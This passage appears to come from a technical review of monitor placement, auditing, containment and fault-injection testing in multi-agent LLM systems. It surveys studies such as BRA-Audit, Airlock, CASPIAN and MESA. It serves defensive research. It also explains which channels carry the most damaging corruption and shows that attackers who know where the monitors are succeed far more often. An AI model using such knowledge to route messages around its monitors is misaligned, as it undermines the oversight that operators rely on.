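e = M⁻¹g, where M = L + κI + W.

The list g contains the push on each agent. L is a matrix with each agent's degree on the diagonal and −1 for each link, I is the identity matrix, and W has the correctors' strengths on its diagonal.

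Itkin's objective is to make the trace of M⁻¹, the sum of its diagonal entries, as small as possible. Each entry is the error that an agent ends up with if a fault pushes that agent with a force of 1. For the refund service, a single corrector of strength 10 gives these totals:

| Corrector on | κ = 0.1 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 13.1 | 2.96 |
| P or R | 4.7 | 2.51 |
| One worker | 5.7 | 2.50 |
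| I or X | 6.7 | 2.42 |

If the common pull is weak, agents depend on their neighbours, and the best place for a monitor is P or R. If it is stronger, the best place is I or X, because each has only one neighbour to steady it when a fault pushes it. The agent that would break every loop is then the worst choice. P and R tie again because the model treats every link as two-way.

The greedy method repeatedly adds the corrector that lowers the trace most per unit of cost. Itkin proves that each corrector helps less once others are in place, unlike in dismantling, where removing R did more after P was gone. Because correctors have diminishing returns, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest reduction the budget allows. If correctors differ in cost, the proof also requires the method to try every starting group of up to three correctors.

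The guarantee covers how much the greedy method reduces the error, not how much error remains. If the total error starts at 10 and the best placement would lower it to 2, the greedy method could leave as much as 4.9.

It also doesn't hold for several things an operator might care about more, including the worst case, which depends on the smallest eigenvalue of M, and changes to links instead of agents. The proof needs M to be symmetric, so it doesn't cover one-way links, and most of the refund service's links are one-way. It doesn't cover average squared error either. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which Itkin revised in September 2026, gives an example of a six-agent network where one placement has a lower trace than another but a higher average squared error.

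Well-placed monitors can still do harm if their corrections arrive late. Suppose an agent adjusts its belief each round by 80 percent of the error it had two rounds earlier. An error of 1 swings to −1.56, then to more than 2, and the swings keep growing. With that delay and no influence from neighbours, the adjustment has to stay below about 62 percent for the error to die out. Itkin's experiments with factual questions don't settle whether LLM agents behave this way.

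### Many medium correctors or a few strong ones

When every agent is linked to every other, the best way to divide a budget depends on how a corrector's strength grows with its cost. If each extra dollar buys less strength than the last, Itkin proves that it is best to spread the budget evenly over all the agents. Putting everything into one corrector is best only if strength rises much faster than cost. If strength rises only moderately faster, spreading the budget is still better, because each increase in the pull on one agent helps less than the last.

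To see which case applies, Itkin gave Qwen3 models some evidence and two candidate answers. On factual questions, the average probability they assigned to the right answer rose from 0.86 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.94 at 1.7 billion, then levelled off at about 0.95. Gemma 4 models levelled off at a similar point, so many small correctors would be the better choice for this task. When predicting the output of computer programs, however, the smaller models were guessing. The average probability rose from 0.49 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.72 at 14 billion, which favours fewer, stronger correctors.

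Spending more on monitors can bring similarly small gains. In *AutoRAS* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels of agent failures 94.9 percent of the time at a cost of $0.31, while GPT-5.4 reached 96.4 percent for $4.89. These figures measure overall agreement, so a monitor could score well and still miss many failures if most labels were "no failure". Itkin's calculation also leaves out any fixed cost of installing and maintaining each corrector, which would favour using fewer correctors.

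Correctors make mistakes too, and a stronger pull spreads those mistakes further. In a second model, where agents copy the majority of their neighbours, Itkin gives a corrector with d links and reliability q a weight of

d × (2q − 1).

With ten links, a corrector that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 8, and one that is right 60 percent of the time has a weight of 2. In a densely connected network, the truth wins only if the correctors' total weight exceeds that of the agents pushing the falsehood. No single corrector may dominate the agents it feeds, either, because if one that is right 70 percent of the time controls the main hub, the whole network can end up wrong the other 30 percent of the time. Several medium correctors on well-connected agents are safer, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

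Itkin tested placement with 25 LLM agents, six of which always pushed the wrong answer. When the agents simply copied opinions, the correct answer had an even chance of prevailing with about two correctors on the best-connected agents, or about seven placed at random. As the agents got more evidence of their own, the advantage of choosing the best-connected agents over random ones shrank from 75 percentage points to zero, because agents anywhere in the network could correct themselves.

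## Moving monitors while the system runs

The placements so far come from a graph of who can send messages to whom, with no record of when. An agent can pass on an error only in messages it sends after the error has reached it, so an error can't follow some of the graph's routes in a particular run.

### Why the order of messages matters

Suppose planner P gives all three workers their questions. After worker C reports to reviewer R, P sends C a follow-up that contains a mistake.

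| Step | Messages |
|---|---|
| 1 | I→P |
| 2 | P→A, P→B, P→C |
| 3 | C→R |
| 4 | P→C, with the mistake |
| 5 | A→R, B→R |
| 6 | R→X |

Although the message graph includes the route P→C→R→X, the mistake can't get past C to affect the payment in this run, because C sent its only report one step before the follow-up arrived. But if C keeps notes, the mistake may affect the next customer's case.

Kempe, Kleinberg and Kumar (2002), in *Connectivity and Inference Problems for Temporal Networks*, call a path time-respecting if the times on its links never decrease. The times on P→C→R are 4 and 3, so it isn't time-respecting. Zschoche, Fluschnik and colleagues (2017), in *The Complexity of Finding Small Separators in Temporal Graphs*, also study a strict version, in which each link needs a later time than the one before. If a log records only the round, P→C and C→R may both be labeled "round 1",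 and the operator can't tell which came first. Allowing equal times is then safer, because it assumes the error could have crossed both links.

Ignoring the order of messages is also safe. Every time-respecting path is a path in the message graph, so monitors that block all the paths in the graph work for any order. But some of those monitors may guard routes that no error could have taken.

### Unrolling the loop

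We can include time in the graph by giving each agent a new node whenever it acts. *An Introduction to Temporal Graphs* (Michail, 2015) describes this as copying all the nodes for each moment and drawing links only from one moment to the next.

Suppose R asks for another round twice and approves the refund in round 3. Planner P becomes P1, P2 and P3, and the workers and R also become three nodes each. I and X act once, so the unrolled graph has 17 nodes. It has 22 links: I→P1, six in each round, R1→P2, R2→P3 and R3→X. If agents remember earlier rounds, we need ten more links, each from one copy of an agent to its next copy, such as A1→A2.

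The unrolled graph has no directed cycles, because every link points forward in time and a cycle would have to return to an earlier moment. This is true of any run of any system, so directed decycling has nothing to remove. An algorithm that ignores the direction of the links would still find loops such as P1–A1–R1–B1–P1, but no error can travel round them.

The original loop now appears as a longer chain of steps. An error in A1 can reach 12 later steps in the three-round run, but only R and X if R approves the refund in the first round. The operator therefore has to choose which steps to check.

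A permanent monitor on R makes three checks in this run. Only R3 sends anything to X, so checking R3 alone would protect the payment. The operator doesn't know in advance which round will be the last, but can get the same result by checking R's approvals and ignoring its requests for another round. But an error in A1 could then corrupt 11 later steps before the check catches it, and the agents would have to redo most of the work. Checking R1 as well adds one check and can catch the error before the second round.

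### Separators when links carry times

Kempe and colleagues showed that Menger's theorem, which equates the size of the smallest separator with the largest number of separate routes, does not always hold for time-respecting paths.

For an example, take an email service with an inbox agent N, a drafter D, an editor E, a legal checker L and a sender S. They exchange seven messages in this order:

1. N→D
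2. D→E
3. D→L
4. E→S
5. N→E
6. E→L
7. L→S

An error can get from N to S through D and E, D and L, E and L, or all three. It can't go through E alone, because E wrote to S before hearing from N. Any two of these routes share an agent, so the largest set of separate routes contains only one. But no single agent is on every route, so blocking them all takes two monitors.

Finding the smallest set of monitors also becomes harder. *On Temporal Graph Exploration* (2015) notes that even deciding whether two separate time-respecting routes exist is NP-complete. Zschoche and colleagues prove that if a path can cross several links in one time step, finding a smallest separator is NP-complete with as few as two time steps. If a path can cross only one link per step, the problem can be solved quickly for up to four steps but is NP-complete for five or more.

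They also find an easier case that may fit some agent systems. An algorithm can find the separator quickly if only a few agents have links that change over time and a path can cross several links per step. If a path can cross only one link per step, the problem stays hard even when no links change. This is because the limited number of steps means that only short routes matter, and blocking only those routes is itself a hard problem.

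These results concern monitors that stay on an agent throughout the run. *Temporal Network Optimization Subject to Connectivity Constraints* (Mertzios, Michail and Spirakis, 2015) shows that a version of Menger's theorem holds again if we remove an agent's outgoing messages at one moment instead of removing the agent. A flow calculation on the unrolled graph then finds the smallest set of these removals. In the email service, that set could be E's message at step 4 and L's at step 7.

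So the problem is easy if the operator pays for each check and hard if the operator pays to install each monitor. With a few dozen agents, an integer program can probably solve the hard version too. The bigger obstacle is that both calculations require knowing the time of every message in advance. An operator may know these times for a fixed nightly job, but not for agents that decide whom to contact as they go.

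### Choosing what to check in each round

*BRA-Audit* (August 2026) deals with this by choosing new checks before every round, based on the unrolled graph up to that point. Wang and colleagues give each output a weight:

weight = rounds since the agent's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on this one).

If two outputs have the same number of dependents, the one from an agent last audited five rounds ago gets five times the weight of one from an agent audited in the latest round.

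An output's exposure is its own weight plus the total weight of everything that feeds into it without passing through an audit. The algorithm tries to minimize the total exposure of all outputs with a fixed number of audits. It picks the output whose audit lowers the total most, recalculates, and repeats until it reaches the limit.

Take one round of the refund service, with every agent audited in the previous round. P has five later outputs that depend on it, so its weight is 6. I has a weight of 7, each worker 3, R 2 and X 1. A single audit leaves these totals:

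| Output audited | Total exposure left |
|---|---|
| None, or X | 117 |
| One worker | 111 |
| R | 93 |
| I | 75 |
| P | 52 |

The algorithm chooses P first. If it can make two audits, it adds R, which lowers the total to 41.

With one audit, this score breaks the tie between P and R in favour of P and leaves the workers' route to the payment open, because it counts how many outputs depend on an error but not how much harm each could do. Wang and colleagues partly correct for this by always auditing the agent that produces the final result in the last round. An operator could also multiply the exposure of X's output by a large number.

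Greedy selection can also miss good combinations because, as in dismantling, a choice can be worth more once others are in place. Auditing one worker lowers the total by 6, and adding a second lowers it by another 6. Adding the third lowers it by 32, because R stops receiving anything that bypassed an audit only when all three are audited.

When an audit is due, the auditor reads back along every branch to the most recent audited output, so it can catch a faulty agent whose own output wasn't chosen. If it finds no problem, the audited output becomes a trusted point, and later audits in that round don't need to read past it. If it finds a problem, the system blocks the affected messages, discards the work based on them, and reruns and re-audits that part before continuing.

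The earlier *AgentsNet* result came from this procedure. With a fifth of the agents malicious, selective audits matched the score reached without an attack and used fewer tokens than PeerGuard. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of audits on 150 hard reasoning questions, where accuracy was 92 percent without an attack and 39 percent under attack with no defence.

| Share of outputs audited | Accuracy under attack | Tokens per question for audits | Tokens per question for redone work | False alarms on clean runs |
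|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 740 | 2,840 | 0% |
| 40% | 86% | 2,090 | 1,810 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 89% | 5,570 | 940 | 12% |

More audits catch errors sooner, so the agents redo less work, but beyond 40 percent the extra audits cost more than they save.

As in the *MAS-Shield* experiments, most of the benefit came from auditing at all rather than from choosing what to audit. With 40 percent of outputs audited at random, accuracy was 82 percent, four points lower than with the algorithm's choices. On a task where agents propose research ideas, random audits raised the score from 0.38 to 0.82, and chosen ones raised it to 0.90. Random placement therefore achieved roughly 85 to 90 percent of the recovery that the algorithm's choices did.

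Removing either part of the weight lowered the score on *AgentsNet*, from 0.82 to 0.79 without the count of dependent outputs and to 0.76 without the time since the last audit. Only the time since the last audit directs audits towards agents that have gone unchecked, so this is some evidence that moving audits around helps more than aiming them at influential outputs. However, the largest of these networks had only 16 agents.

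### Containing an error after an alert

*BRA-Audit* selects where to look for errors. *Airlock* (November 2026) starts after someone or something reports a faulty output, and uses its log to trace where the error has gone.

The trace follows time-respecting paths. It marks a step as tainted if the step is the reported source, or if it read another step's output after that other step became tainted. In the earlier example of P's late follow-up, the trace would mark C but not R.

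The software can then respond in two ways. Its default, full quarantine, pauses every tainted task and holds back its outputs and planned actions. The alternative, a minimum cut, separates tainted tasks from the actions the operator wants to protect while stopping as little healthy work as possible. It can pause a task, withdraw one of its permissions or block a request at the receiving end. If A's wrong price has reached R but X hasn't paid, the minimum cut might only withdraw permission for that one payment.

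The cut also has to take effect in time. The calculation relies on a command only if

current time + 50 milliseconds + the site's response time < earliest time of the action.

The default response time is 400 milliseconds. If X could pay in 300 milliseconds, the calculation doesn't rely on a 400-millisecond command to stop the payment.

Finding the minimum-weight cut is NP-hard in general, because one command can affect several agents at once, for example by revoking a password they share. If each command affects only one agent, and any two commands for the same agent either don't overlap or one covers everything the other does, a single flow calculation gives the exact answer. This calculation took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests.

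Agents keep working during this process, so the software first puts temporary holds around the tainted tasks. It waits until every site has confirmed the holds and the central log has caught up, then recalculates the cut and releases the holds it no longer needs. Once every site has confirmed the holds, no tainted step can trigger a protected action, provided the alert identified the true source and every action passes through the software. Confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds, and the guarantee doesn't cover actions that happen before then.

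One test used a smart-home service in which a planner gives an assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry. The assistant answers users' questions and switches a lamp. The table shows averages over five runs for each response, with an alert either at the start or 15 seconds after the assistant began work.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands, early alert | Wrong lamp commands, late alert | Correct answers out of 45, early alert |
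|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Block the faulty output | 0 | 13 | 45 |
| Cut the source's future links | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Stop the source's whole team | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Minimum cut | 0 | 0 | 9 |

If the alert comes before any agent has read the schedule, blocking the faulty output is the best response. If the alert comes late, blocking achieves nothing because the wrong entry is already in the assistant's memory. Stopping the whole team then works as well as full quarantine, since both prevent every wrong lamp command and silence the assistant. An automation agent that never read the schedule keeps working normally in all three cases.

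The minimum cut keeps the assistant running after a late alert, but this also lets it keep answering from the corrupted schedule. The assistant gave about 33 such answers per run, and none were correct. The operator had marked lamp commands as protected and answers as unprotected, so the cut did what the operator asked. In a service where a wrong answer could hurt someone, answers would need protection too.

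The case for tracing is stronger in the other workflows, where errors had often spread to other teams. Stopping the source's team prevented all further harmful actions in 15 of 54 runs, and blocking its output did so in three. Full quarantine and the minimum cut succeeded in all 54. In another set of tests, agents running on several models prepared real meeting rooms from a shared calendar. Neither full quarantine nor the minimum cut let through a wrong protected action after the alert. When the top planner misread the calendar, the assistant could answer five of six questions correctly under the minimum cut, but none under full quarantine.

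Full quarantine, the simpler method, may be enough for ordinary workflows. Across 48 matched runs, the minimum cut preserved only 4.3 percentage points more healthy work, a difference that could be due to chance, and it needed about twice as many control messages. It preserved much more work than quarantine, 100 percent compared with 54 percent, only when faulty agents were rapidly creating new tasks. The evidence for respecting deadlines is even weaker. When commands were delayed by four seconds, a version that ignored deadlines allowed a harmful action in one of 12 runs, while the full version allowed none.

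In most of these tests, the alert also identified exactly which output was faulty. In 36 runs where the alert identified only a later symptom, the software started from its best estimate of the source, and 27 of those runs had no further harmful actions. Network size also limits the software. When the log fell behind in the test with 63 agents, the software stopped every harmful action after the alert in only one of 22 runs.

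### Raising the alert

*CASPIAN* could supply that alert. After every turn, Venkatesh and colleagues estimate how strongly each agent influences every other agent. They measure how much one agent's activity helps to predict another's, beyond what the other agent's own history predicts. They arrange the estimates in a matrix and calculate its two largest singular values, λ1 and λ2, which roughly measure the strength of the two main patterns in which influence spreads.

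Busy agents can raise both values without anything being wrong. The method therefore also tracks the gap between them,

gap = 1 − λ2/λ1.

A shrinking gap between λ1 and λ2 suggests that separate streams of influence are starting to reinforce each other. The method flags this as a possible problem when λ1 and the sum λ1 + λ2 both rise while the gap shrinks. For example, if λ1 goes from 2 to 2.4 and λ2 from 0.8 to 1.8, the gap as a fraction of λ1 falls from 0.6 to 0.25.

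The method declares a cascade at once if influence has also shifted abruptly or spread across several channels, and if the network contains a path strong enough to carry it. Otherwise it waits about 1/gap turns (four in this example) and declares a cascade if the warning signs persist. The test for an abrupt shift seems to add little. It compares the relative rise in λ2/λ1 with the absolute rise, and the relative rise is almost always larger because the ratio is almost always below 1. So whenever the gap shrinks, the method will nearly always find an abrupt shift, and whether it waits depends on the path test.

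It still did much better than the alternatives. In AutoGen, it detected 79 percent of attacks within five turns, compared with 52 percent for the best competing method. In a system where agents debate each other, the figures were 75 and 47 percent.

Five turns may be too late to stop a payment. A refund case can end after two rounds, so the check on R's approval has to stay in place whatever the detector does. Detection suits failures that build up over a long run, such as a false claim that spreads through shared notes.

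The method also identifies the agent where the cascade began, and it was correct for 73 to 86 percent of successful attacks, depending on the system. If an operator passed its answer straight to *Airlock*, the tracing would start from the wrong agent in 14 to 27 percent of those attacks. It would be safer to quarantine everything downstream of the two or three most likely sources, then narrow the quarantine once someone has found the actual source.

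*GUARDIAN* connects detection to removal more directly. Zhou and colleagues train a model to reconstruct the agents' messages and links in each round, then exclude the agent it reconstructs least accurately from later rounds. The method needs no examples of past attacks, but it can exclude an agent that stands out because it is the only one that is right.

### When a fixed placement is enough

A fixed set of monitors makes sense when the links rarely change and the worst harm always passes through the same agent. In the refund service, the monitor on R's approvals should never move. If the operator can run more checks, the additional monitors can rotate among P and the workers, giving priority to whichever agent has gone unchecked longest.

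A run that takes an unusual route through known links doesn't call for a new placement. These changes do:

- An agent, link, shared file or permission appears that wasn't in the graph.
- A monitor fails, or its recall drops after a change of model.
- An agent gains the power to do something irreversible.
- An investigation finds that an error took a route missing from the graph.

The operator can restore the guarantee without waiting for a full recalculation. If a new link joins two unmonitored pieces, a perfect monitor at either end of the link separates them again at once. A monitor on a newly added agent does the same for all of that agent's links. Over time, these repairs use more monitors than necessary, so the operator should recompute the whole set once enough repairs have built up, and can do that between runs.

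After an alert during a run, the operator should first contain the problem by tracing and holding the messages that other agents have already read, because moving the monitors doesn't recall them. The operator can then work out a better placement for the next run.

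## Testing a placement by injecting faults

A set of monitors can look right on the graph and still fail because the operator missed a channel, misjudged how errors spread or overestimated what the monitors catch. Fault injection can expose these mistakes before a real failure does. The operator corrupts one agent or message in a test and sees what changes downstream.

### A test that a placement can fail

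1. Run the system on many tasks without faults, and keep only the tasks it gets right.
2. Corrupt one agent's output, or the message on one channel, and let everything else run normally.
3. Check that the bad message reached its receiver.
4. Compare the final result with the clean run. If a correct result has become wrong, the fault was harmful.
5. Do this for every agent or channel, then repeat the harmful faults with the monitors switched on and count how many they stop.

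Steps 1 and 3 are easy to skip. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected a fault only if the same agent had first solved the task without it, since otherwise a wrong answer might have nothing to do with the fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scheduled 16,200 faults, but 318 never reached their target. Counting those runs would have made the agents look more resistant to faults than they were.

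Step 4 compares results because many failures are not immediately visible. When a message arrived readable but incomplete, 76 percent of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign. A run can also produce a correct result despite an error. In one set of tests by Zhou and colleagues, every run with a fault still succeeded, but in 97 percent of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence.

The number of faults a placement stops means little without a baseline. Comparing it with a random placement of the same size shows whether the choice of agents matters. In *BRA-Audit*, random audits achieved most of the benefit. Comparing it with monitoring the agents with the most links shows whether the algorithm improves on a simple rule, and comparing it with the best possible placement shows how much room for improvement is left.

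Suppose the refund service can have one perfect monitor, on any agent except X, and every link transmits errors. The tester plants one fault in each of the seven agents and counts how many of the faults no longer cause a wrong payment.

| Placement | Faults stopped, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| R, the best possible | 6 |
| The agent with the most links (P and R tie) | 4 on average |
| A random agent | 2 on average |
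| P | 2 |

P is a smallest decycling set, yet it stops no more wrong payments than a random choice.

A single run can show that a placement fails to limit corruption to C agents. In this test, software that knows the planted fault can act as a perfect monitor, blocking the fault wherever a monitored agent sends it. If the fault still reaches another piece of the network, the graph is missing a channel. In the refund service, the tester could plant a price of $180 in A's report and block it at R. If X pays $180 anyway, the price reached X by another route, such as a shared file.

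Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. If no error escapes in n independent runs, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. So 300 runs without an escape rule out only rates above about 1 percent.

### Choosing the faults

The kind of fault can matter as much as its position. In the workflow that Zhou and colleagues found most robust, altering the content of a message made 99.6 percent of shopping tasks fail but only 3.1 percent of software tasks. Leaving out part of the message made 53 percent of shopping tasks and all software tasks fail. Testing with only one kind of fault could therefore lead to monitors being put in the wrong place.

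Naturally occurring failures are a good guide to which faults to inject. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu and colleagues found that layered systems were especially prone to withholding or ignoring information, while centralised systems were prone to failures in checking the work. Part of this difference may come from the frameworks rather than the layouts, since each framework used only one layout.

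When an agent passes on a planted error, the tester should also check whether the agent had a chance to notice it. In one *SSCBench* test, a tool falsely reported that it had changed a flight booking. Agents relied on the report in 101 of 141 runs, but they had already seen the unchanged booking in only 17 of those 101. In another comparison, removing a cue to reread the booking raised the number of runs in which agents relied on the false report from 76 to all 115. Getting an agent to check the record earlier may therefore help as much as adding a monitor.

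The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults for these tests by corrupting model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It records clean and faulty runs in the same format, but the user has to compare them.

### How many runs it takes

The same agents can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Depending on the agent and its settings, the success rates of the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points.

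This variation remained when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, was set to zero. That setting also cut one agent's success rate from 31 to 20 percent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. An operator should test the agents with the settings they will use in practice.

Suppose two placements stop shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful faults. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the tester needs about

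n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

faults for each placement. *evalci* (2026) presents software that does this kind of calculation.

Testing both placements on the same faults takes fewer runs, because some faults are easy to stop and others hard whichever placement is in use. If exactly one of the placements stops the fault in a share d of cases, the number becomes

n = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)².

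| Shares stopped | Different faults for each placement | Same faults, d = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 31 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 150 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 620 |

Two placements that share most of their monitors will usually stop the same faults, so d is small and the saving is large.

These numbers assume independent trials. Trials on the same task are related, because an easy task stays easy each time it is run, so a hundred faults in each of 20 tasks tell us less than 2,000 independent trials would. Miller found that allowing for related questions can triple the standard error, and making up for that would take nine times as many trials. Adding new tasks helps more than repeating old ones. In one of Miller's examples, running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

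Comparisons based on very few runs are close to guesswork. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that when coding agents were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of possible draws. Detecting the largest differences in that study would have taken about 20 to 66 runs of each agent.

### MESA: which channels do the most damage

The largest test of monitor placement so far is *MESA*, in which Li and colleagues ranked channels instead of agents. They used eight layouts: a chain, a ring, a hub, a hierarchy, a hybrid, a full mesh and two random graphs. Each had 5 to 7 agents and 4 to 22 channels.

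The agents worked on three types of task. In customer service, five agents with different roles decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs, and each saw only the records its role required. In software engineering, all agents saw the same specification. In debates, identical agents discussed the same question. To attack a channel, the team replaced its messages with plausible but wrong information and checked whether a correct result became wrong.

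The ranking averages each channel's rank on eight equally weighted measures, none of which uses results from these attacks. Six describe the channel's position in the graph, including how many shortest paths use it, whether an alternative route exists and how many links its sender and receiver have. The other two come from clean runs and measure how much accuracy drops when the team removes the channel or replaces its messages with empty filler.

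The team then asked what share of all successful attacks had entered through the top-ranked channels. With a budget of 10 percent of channels in customer service, the results were:

| How the channels were chosen | Successful attacks covered |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.5% |
| Graph position alone | 16.9% |
| MESA's full ranking | 33.9% |
| Best possible, using the attack results | 39.6% |

Graph position alone was barely better than chance, which fits the weak correlation in *ValueFlow*. Almost all of the improvement came from testing which messages the agents needed. At a 20 percent budget, adding the masking test to the graph measures raised coverage by 19 points, and adding the removal test in its place raised coverage by 14.

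Each budget is rounded up to a whole number of channels, so the budgets are larger than their stated percentages. The main comparison used the five layouts other than the mesh and the random graphs. For four of those, a 10 percent budget is one channel, which in the chain is a quarter of all channels. Averaged over the five layouts, the 10 percent budget covers about 16 percent of channels, which explains why random choice did better than 10 percent.

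This comparison does not test decycling or separators, because it counts an attack as covered only if the attack enters through a chosen channel. A monitor further downstream gets no credit. In the refund service, a monitor on R→X can stop a wrong price that enters on A→R, but this score would count the attack as missed. Also, all channels in a directed ring have equivalent positions, so no graph measure could distinguish them.

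The ranking worked best when agents held different information. In software engineering, it beat random choice by only 1.2 points, probably because agents could check a suspicious message against the specification. On the random graphs, its average correlation with the damage was 0.19, and the result could have been chance for four of the five models. The ranking still worked when the team rebuilt the customer-service system in another framework, LangGraph, where the correlations were 0.71 and 0.86 for the two models tested.

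### What happened with a real detector

Li and colleagues also placed a working detector on the chosen channels. It checked whether a message's claims agreed with the receiver's other evidence. When it flagged a message, it substituted a neutral placeholder and let the agents continue.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented (95% interval) | Accuracy without attacks | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|
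| 20%, random | 14.0% (0.1–29.4) | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| 20%, MESA | 32.2% (21.0–44.2) | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| 40%, MESA | 33.1% (17.7–47.7) | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| All | 34.0% (15.6–53.5) | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Monitoring the 20 percent of channels that MESA chose prevented nearly as many attacks as monitoring all of them, with less than a quarter of the detector calls. MESA's 18-point advantage over random choice is uncertain because the test had only ten combinations of model and layout, which made the intervals wide.

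The detector was the main limit. Even when it monitored every channel, it failed to prevent two thirds of the attacks, and no placement can make up for that. An operator with this detector should improve it before refining the placement.

The detector wrongly flagged about 14 percent of harmless messages under either placement, but accuracy without attacks was four points lower with MESA's placement than with random placement. False alarms did more harm on the channels that mattered most. If all wrong results are equally bad, whatever their cause, MESA's placement beats random placement only when more than about 18 percent of tasks face an attack that would otherwise succeed. The threshold is much lower if attacks cause worse mistakes than false alarms do.

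### Why chains did worse than meshes

In customer service, corrupting one channel changed the result about 35 percent of the time in the chain and 10 percent in the mesh. Based on connectivity alone, the mesh would seem to need more monitoring, because a decycling algorithm would place three monitors in a mesh of five agents and none in an undirected chain.

In the chain, each agent hears from only one other agent, so a corrupted message may be its only information. In the mesh, an agent can send the same facts to four others, and corrupting one channel leaves three correct copies. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by adding a second route from the agent that gathers evidence to the one that makes the decision. When the first route lost its message, the second raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the fault came before the routes split, the second route changed the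 success rate by less than one point.

So the mesh has an advantage only when the fault is in a message, not in the agent that wrote it. If the agent misreads a record, all four copies are wrong. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted every route in one test, none of the 18 runs succeeded, compared with all 18 when one route stayed clean. A tester should therefore corrupt whole agents as well as single channels, especially in a mesh.

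A mesh also has more channels that can go wrong. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying a bad message during a task. With the rates above, the chain's four channels would cause about 1.4 failures per 1,000 tasks, and the mesh's 20 would cause about 2. The mesh is safer when a single random channel is attacked, but may be less safe when every channel can carry bad messages.

### Sherlock: which steps to check first

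*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrupted steps instead of channels. It collected over 15,000 traces from more than 100 workflows planned by a language model. About half of the faults replaced a step's output, and the rest changed its instructions or removed earlier context, in proportions taken from a study of real failures. The paper defines a step's vulnerability as the average drop in final accuracy when that step fails.

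Last steps were the most vulnerable, followed by first steps. Later steps could often correct a mistake in the middle, but no step follows the last one, so the vulnerability of last steps is partly a result of the test's design. When the first step misinterpreted the task, the error carried through to every later step. Steps with more inputs were more vulnerable, while the number of outputs made little or no difference.

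*Share-Borne AI Virus* counted corrupted agents and found that the most widely read agents spread the most infections. *Sherlock* measures one final answer, so its finding about outputs doesn't necessarily conflict with this. If an error that reaches one agent is enough to make the answer wrong, reaching ten agents makes the answer no worse.

The result about inputs also seems to contradict *MESA*, which ranks a channel as less critical if its receiver has many inputs, but both can be true of reviewer R. Having three findings to compare makes R better able to reject one bad message. If R makes a mistake in combining them, though, it doesn't help that all three findings were correct.

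The resulting rule is to monitor the last step, then the first, then the others from most inputs to fewest. In the refund service, the order is X, I, R (three inputs), then P (two inputs).

Decycling breaks all three loops with one monitor, on P or R. *Sherlock*'s rule puts the first two monitors on X and I, which leaves all three loops unbroken until the third monitor is added. The rule protects payments better, provided the monitor on X can look up the findings behind each payment. If the check must happen before X gets its instructions, the first monitor goes on I instead. In the test at the start of this section, a monitor on I would stop one fault out of seven, compared with six for a monitor on R.

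Ro and colleagues found that their rule gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks with the same budget. They did not compare it with the best possible placement or with monitoring the steps that have the most links. The full system raised accuracy by 18.3 percent on average, but it also chose a suitable kind of check for each step, so the placement accounts for only part of that gain.

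### What these tests leave out

*MESA* took about 240,000 runs to study graphs of at most seven agents. Testing each of 1,000 agents on just 100 tasks would take 100,000 runs for a single layout. The operator of a large system could instead simulate most failures from measured transmission rates and check the predictions by injecting faults into a sample of agents. Neither *MESA* nor *Sherlock* tested a decycling or dismantling set.

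The largest model in the *MESA* tests had 27 billion parameters, and most steps in *Sherlock* ran on a model with 8 billion. More capable agents may correct more errors, or they may write more convincing ones.

Li and colleagues also corrupted several channels at once. When they corrupted two, attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time on MESA's top-ranked channels and 35 percent of the time on random ones. When they corrupted five, the success rate was slightly higher on random channels, at 50 percent against 47. The smallest layouts have only four or five channels, so corrupting five left little room for the two selections to differ there.

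One fault can also turn into several during a run. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) show that agents that have accepted a false claim keep spreading it after a defence stops the original attacker. By the third round, attacks through tools succeeded 30 percentage points more often when the defence ignored these misled agents than when it also dealt with them. A test that ends as soon as a monitor blocks the source would miss this continued spread.

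A ranking of the most damaging channels is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and an attacker who can infer which channels are monitored can use the others. In one *MESA* test with a fixed placement, attacks succeeded 9 percent of the time when the attacker did not know which channels were monitored and 58 percent of the time when the attacker did. Drawing the monitored channels at random from the top four before each run lowered the informed attacker's success rate to 48 percent but raised the less informed attacker's rate to 13 percent.

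Changing the placement helps only a little. A separator depends less on secrecy because, if every route to X passes through a monitor, an attacker who knows where the monitors are still has to get a bad message past at least one. An operator can keep the separator's monitors fixed, vary the others, restrict access to the ranking, and include testers who know the placement.

### A checklist for judging a placement

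- **Purpose.** Which harm should the monitors prevent, and does the test measure that harm?
- **Graph.** Does it include shared files, memory and tools, with the direction of each link? Ask what happened when testers planted an error and looked for it where it should not have been able to go.
- **Faults.** Did the testers corrupt agents as well as messages, use several kinds of fault and confirm that each one arrived?
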